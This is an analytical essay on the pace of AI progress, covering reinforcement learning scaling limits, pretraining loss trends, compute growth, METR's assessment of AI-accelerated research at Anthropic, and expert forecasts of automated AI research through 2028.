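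**Limits on scaling reinforcement learning.** Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their training compute (the computing power used to train a model), but they can't keep doing so once it uses a large part. Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it.

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year before |
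|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30 times |
| 2 | 900 | 50% | 450 | 15 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 50% | 1,350 | 3 times |

From year 3, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. If ability depends on how many times reinforcement learning compute has multiplied, the company can't repeat the burst of progress from the earlier years, when that compute grew faster.

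Longer tasks make the problem worse. An attempt that uses two million tokens requires at least a thousand times as much compute to generate as one that uses 2,000, and it may still produce only a single pass-or-fail result. If every attempt at a hard task fails, a model trained with a method like DeepSeek's learns nothing from that task.

AI progress showed no sign of slowing in the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162 in June. The rise of about 12 points in five months is roughly twice the usual rate of 14 points a year, although the June score alone has a margin of error of about three points either way. But better pretraining could have offset a slowdown in reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't check this without knowing how companies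 divide their compute.

**Transfer to judgment tasks.** There is little direct evidence on whether training on checkable problems improves judgment. The DeepSeek model trained only on such problems was limited at writing and open-ended questions. Over the past year, models got better at METR's task of designing AI evaluations. This may reflect some transfer, but those models also had better pretraining and other kinds of training, any of which could explain the improvement. A clean test would be to train one base model only on checkable problems and compare its judgment before and after. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

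### Pretraining

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model that has already learned to predict text. Developers measure how well this earlier stage, pretraining, has worked by its loss. They show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, its loss on them, also called log-perplexity, is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3 = 1.07. Lower is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.9, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

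OpenAI published its record of model losses on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that other AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

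*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Two straight lines fit the points well, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size, data and compute, would suggest a slowdown instead.

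The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could use the ideas and computing power that had built up over those two years. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog, and loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up.

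The earlier data support this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A recovery from such a long stall would look steep even if AI had contributed nothing to it. But catching up can't fully explain the fast decline in loss if it continues for several more models, so new data should help settle the question.

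There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change loss per token even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little unseen text for the test. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

Loss is a poor guide to how much agents will improve. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gain would have taken more than three and a half years. METR's 50% time horizon also rose from about 4 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4 to more than three hours for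 GPT-5, while the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed.

Loss is an average over every token, including many easy ones, and it doesn't measure whether an agent notices that it has deleted the wrong file. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code and act as an assistant. Faster pretraining should therefore give companies better models to turn into agents, but loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that agents will improve seven times as fast.

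Better data may matter more to pretraining than better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Patel and Han trained the models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If this holds for leading companies, progress depends heavily on finding and filtering good text. But the experiments were much smaller than the training runs for leading models, and some design improvements may help only at larger scale.

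### Computing power

Companies need computing power to train models, run agents and test research ideas. In October, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Growth in 2023 was roughly sixfold. At the current rate, quarterly sales would provide about six times as much computing power in two years.

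Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November, estimates that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while ordinary computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. An agent writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read much of the model from memory. Newer chips do this better than their arithmetic speed alone would suggest, which accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. It would continue at this pace only if later chips brought a similar improvement on top of the growth in sales.

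The supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory built into AI chips, limits how many of these chips manufacturers can make. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from projected shipments of this memory that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

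Even that may not satisfy demand. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Companies also can't use chips for training or experiments while those chips are serving customers. More capacity for agents helps most on tasks where a program can pick out the best of many attempts.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The other possible cause is AI's contribution to AI research. On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

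METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
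| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Either way, the doubling applies to Anthropic's models on tasks with clear answers, and may not apply to the whole industry.

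METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. The estimate rests partly on METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also thinks other factors played a role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasoning.

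According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts with full access might disagree about it. Outsiders can examine the rise in benchmark scores, but they largely have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause.

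Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The exact figure matters mainly because a doubling due to AI is one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

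**Did Anthropic only catch up?** *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments by a pseudonymous writer, makes a strong case against METR's explanation. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later.

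This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, and it fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause at the start. It fits the latest scores less well. If each company had sped up only once, the best ECI score in the industry should still be rising at about 14 points a year. The jump to 174 suggests a further acceleration, but a few months of scores aren't enough to establish one.

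The jump in capability from a larger model can also be mistaken for faster research. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's data and finds that they fit a one-off jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the public models alone could suggest a jump with no change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. The data therefore support an acceleration at Anthropic, though probably less than a doubling if part of the rise came from larger models. The 80% figure for AI's share has much weaker public support.

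### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's measures of its own AI use have risen far more than its pace of progress. Infobae reported in October, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to a September post by the company, which based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

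If code output grows 45-fold while progress doubles, then most of the extra code adds little, or other work is holding researchers back, and probably both. Engineers who can produce code with little effort will try ideas that they would not have spent an afternoon on before, and many of those ideas will fail.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must nevertheless be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

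Progress comes from more training compute and from more efficient use of it. If the two contributed equally before, and growth in compute has not changed, then efficiency must now improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If efficiency used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

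Better efficiency in turn requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives:

speed of efficiency gains = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times as much, as if every Anthropic researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day.

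Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Claude also seems to lead too little of the work to explain a tenfold gain. If it did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, output would rise only 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). The remaining gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, which is possible, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

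### Bottlenecks in experiments and judgment

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's report made him think it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but he sees only moderate new evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without additional compute.

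In Davidson's account of the feedback loop, better models provide more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. METR's report suggests that the link from better models to more labour is much stronger than Davidson had thought. The link from labour to effort is less certain, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Some economists expected a shortage of compute to cancel almost all the benefit of extra labour. A doubling of progress is evidence against that view, but the shortage could still come later.

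Two simple models show why the present data can't settle this. The middle column uses Cotra's formula with a fixed amount of experiment compute. The right-hand column assumes that a research result used to take three-quarters of its time in work that AI can speed up and one-quarter in waiting for experiments, which AI can't speed up:

speed of research = 1 ÷ (0.75 ÷ research labour + 0.25)

| Research labour | Speed with Cotra's formula | Speed when a quarter of the time is waiting |
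|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 10.0 | 3.9 |

With ten times the labour, the two models' results are almost the same. With a hundred times, research speeds up tenfold in one model, while in the other the speedup can never exceed fourfold. Anthropic could therefore see signs of strong acceleration today and still be close to a limit. Researchers could raise that limit by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better, but some findings may appear only in very large training runs.

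According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. METR's conclusion deserves weight because its staff saw the data, but it covers well-specified tasks. Human judgment may be a separate limit, since people still have to choose which questions to pursue and decide whether a surprising result is real. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgment, and the company's data on delegated tasks, cited by Naam, show how far agents still fall short on real research work.

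If agents produce ideas and code faster than people can assess them, researchers will spend more of their time reviewing. Models with better judgment would reduce this work, but judgment is the ability that reinforcement learning improves least directly. Davidson expects automating AI research to double or triple the pace of progress, even if the feedback loop turns out to be weak.

### Deliberate delay

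Companies can also choose to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

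The delay will probably have little effect on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its December response to Amodei that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers are continuing smaller-scale work during the pause and can use any resulting improvements in the postponed training run. Other companies have not stopped their own work.

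Pachocki has proposed a more lasting restraint, in which companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such limits could slow progress far more than a six-week pause if the leading companies kept to them. But a limit based on loss would restrict only pretraining. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning without any fall in loss.

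## What do forecasters expect by the end of 2028?

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence disagree by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. Over the past two years, most forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but some well-known predictions overestimated how fast agents would change ordinary work.

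### Extending METR's trend

The simplest forecast extends METR's chart. In November 2026 the leading agents had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, if the reported working week refers to METR's usual measure. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it will be:

horizon = 40 hours × 2^(m ÷ d)

The latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, compared with METR's original long-run figure of seven months. The table also gives 80% horizons, which are about a tenth of the 50% horizons, based on the slope that fits METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

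| Doubling time | Success rate | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 3.6 months | 80% | 4 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| 7 months | 50% | 40 hours | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| 7 months | 80% | 4 hours | 13 hours | 43 hours |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. At the fast rate, agents in late 2028 would complete half of the tasks that take such an employee two years, and at the slow rate, half of those that take about eleven weeks.

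The seven-month rate has already underestimated progress once. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a lecture at MIT's CBMM, used it to predict that in early 2027 a model would succeed at a full day's work half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that point in February 2026. For the seven-month rate to hold from now on, progress would have to slow to about half its present speed. The fast rate will hold only if whatever caused the recent acceleration lasts another two years.

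Agents do much worse on the work people give them than on METR's tasks, so neither rate is a forecast of how many jobs they will take over. On OpenAI's internal tasks, their estimated 50% horizon in October was about 2.2 hours, an eighteenth of METR's figure. If that ratio stayed the same, the horizon on those tasks would reach about 220 hours (five and a half weeks of work) in two years at the fast rate and 24 hours (three days) at the slow one. Agents would still fail half the tasks of that length. The gap will shrink if agents' judgment catches up with their coding, and widen if training keeps favouring tasks that a program can check.

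The measure may also stop making sense for very long tasks. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and most software projects that take years consist largely of shorter tasks. Agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

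Dividing a project this way also requires much higher reliability than a 50% horizon implies. A 4,000-hour project contains fifty 80-hour tasks. If agents complete each one 80% of the time and nobody catches the failures, the whole project succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per task, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Agents could redo failed tasks if a check caught each failure, but many projects have no such check.

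The AI Futures Project used to prefer forecasting from time horizons, but now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows what horizon AI would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### What each forecaster predicts

The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave his forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The forecasters' dates refer to different events, and OpenAI's date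 is a target.

| Who | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development on purpose |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
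| Patel | AI is as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly within months |
| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | AI speeds up AI research enormously using roughly the same chips and data | 10% to 20% within three years |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

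**Company targets.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the March 2028 goal in October 2025. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as saying it was "plausible" that the company would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by then. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "strong progress". Companies set targets to tell investors and staff what they are trying to do, and OpenAI will decide for itself whether it has met this one, as it did with the research intern.

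Anthropic has gone further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction should be more precise and is unlikely to come true.

The AI Futures Project is independent of the AI companies, though it campaigns for a pause in AI development. In August Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human researchers before 2029. Less than three months later, all the group's forecasters expected this in 2027. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI is progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate.

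They then estimated the date in several ways. Running their model and keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives the earliest median, February 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads point to late 2027, and its staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028.

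Most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date is especially doubtful. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The forecast therefore relies on a few unusual simulations from a model that its creators say was wrong. METR's estimate could also be too high, and outsiders can't check it without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to go public at the time.

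Earlier this year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel has since changed that estimate, mainly because of how fast AI has progressed in mathematics and the evidence that it is already accelerating AI research. Erdil thinks the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration is too weak to justify high confidence, whereas Kokotajlo puts the chance of such acceleration above 50%.

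Erdil, a sceptic only by comparison, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men think a 10% to 20% chance of a runaway acceleration within three years is high enough that society needs a plan for it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who studied agent reliability, give no date because they doubt there will be a single turning point. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent superintelligent beings. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said this view holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no milestone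 in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In a later post about Anthropic's data on Claude's share of its research, Narayanan predicted that automating every task in most office jobs would not cause an abrupt change. AI would do whatever people can specify as a task, and people would do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. Programming is the precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

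METR's report appeared after that post. A doubling of Anthropic's progress is more than a moderate gain, though far smaller than the rise in the company's code output. Narayanan's exception for self-improving AI makes the general view hard to refute. The prediction about office jobs is easier to test, since it would be wrong if companies automated every task and then no longer needed the people.

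### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Most members of one forecasting panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

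Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd's comparison leans towards measures that are easy to score, and AI has improved fastest on these. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

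Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for underestimating the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is at the top of the January range and well below the March figure, which suggests the first forecast was too low and the second too high.

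The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. When they published it, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

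| Measure | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% horizon | The curve in the published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's contribution to the speed of AI research | Rising through 2025 | Behind the predicted pace |

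The published graph contained an error, and compared with a typical run of the original model, the 80% horizon was almost exactly on pace. The authors graded their own predictions and estimated that progress on the measurable ones ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Other ways of averaging the results gave between 58% and 84%. The scenario correctly predicted that consumer agents for tasks such as ordering food would struggle to attract many users, while coding agents began to change programming.

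In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario's timeline. In November, their group estimated that it was five months ahead. Real progress since February could explain much of that reversal, but the reversal also depends heavily on METR's estimate.

**Some earlier predictions were too optimistic.** In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) still tracks the claim. Agents started doing useful work in 2025, especially in programming, but such a change in companies' output is hard to find, and McKinsey's surveys show no clear rise in profits from AI.

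The ledger also tracks a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's code at 80% in May 2026, according to Salvaggio, and at more than 90% in September. Todd finds that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Independent observers have made the same mistake. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached only two to four hours, depending on the version of METR's tests. Agents passed eight hours about six months later than in that scenario.

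### Why the dates differ

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Most of the forecasters here expect AI to do a growing share of AI research. They disagree about whether AI that is good at checkable tasks will also develop good judgment, what else could hold research back, and how quickly other organisations will change.

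Patel argues that AI research needs less judgment than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it can measure whether a recipe works. Toby Ord has objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

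The comparison works best for ideas that a company can test cheaply. A computer can check a finished proof at little cost, but testing a recipe may require a large, expensive training run, and someone has to choose which recipes to test that way.

The AI Futures Project's February 2027 date assumes that AI is already quite good at such choices. In the median simulation behind it, AI in September 2026 was about as good as a median human researcher at choosing promising experiments, an ability called "research taste". The direct evidence is less favourable, since OpenAI's researchers and Epoch AI's staff both found fault with how models plan research. If AI's research taste is well below the median researcher's, the February date is too early even if METR is right about the speed-up.

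Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens when AI improves but the supply of chips and data does not. Kokotajlo expects fully automated research to speed up dramatically and quickly fix AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something. Erdil doubts that the feedback loop would last long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. Naam is also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The doubling of progress at Anthropic is compatible with either view.

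Narayanan adds a problem that more chips would not solve. Individual researchers have become more productive, but science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. If every researcher uses the same few AI models, their ideas may become more alike, and a company might not notice for years that it has stopped exploring good alternatives.

The AI Futures Project's first milestone is about what AI could do inside an AI company, where the users are experts and the owners badly want it to work. Other organisations adopting agents have to decide what to delegate, connect the agents to their records and check the results. AI Forecast Ledger cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up.

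Patel accepts much of this for today's models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that these models are less useful because they still lack basic learning abilities, and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel and Kokotajlo expect automated research to produce AI that can learn a job as a new employee does. Companies would then have much less to adapt. Narayanan expects people to keep the parts of a job that nobody can write down, however good the AI becomes. By the end of 2028, an AI company could have the automated researcher that OpenAI is aiming for while an insurer still requires a person to approve each claim.
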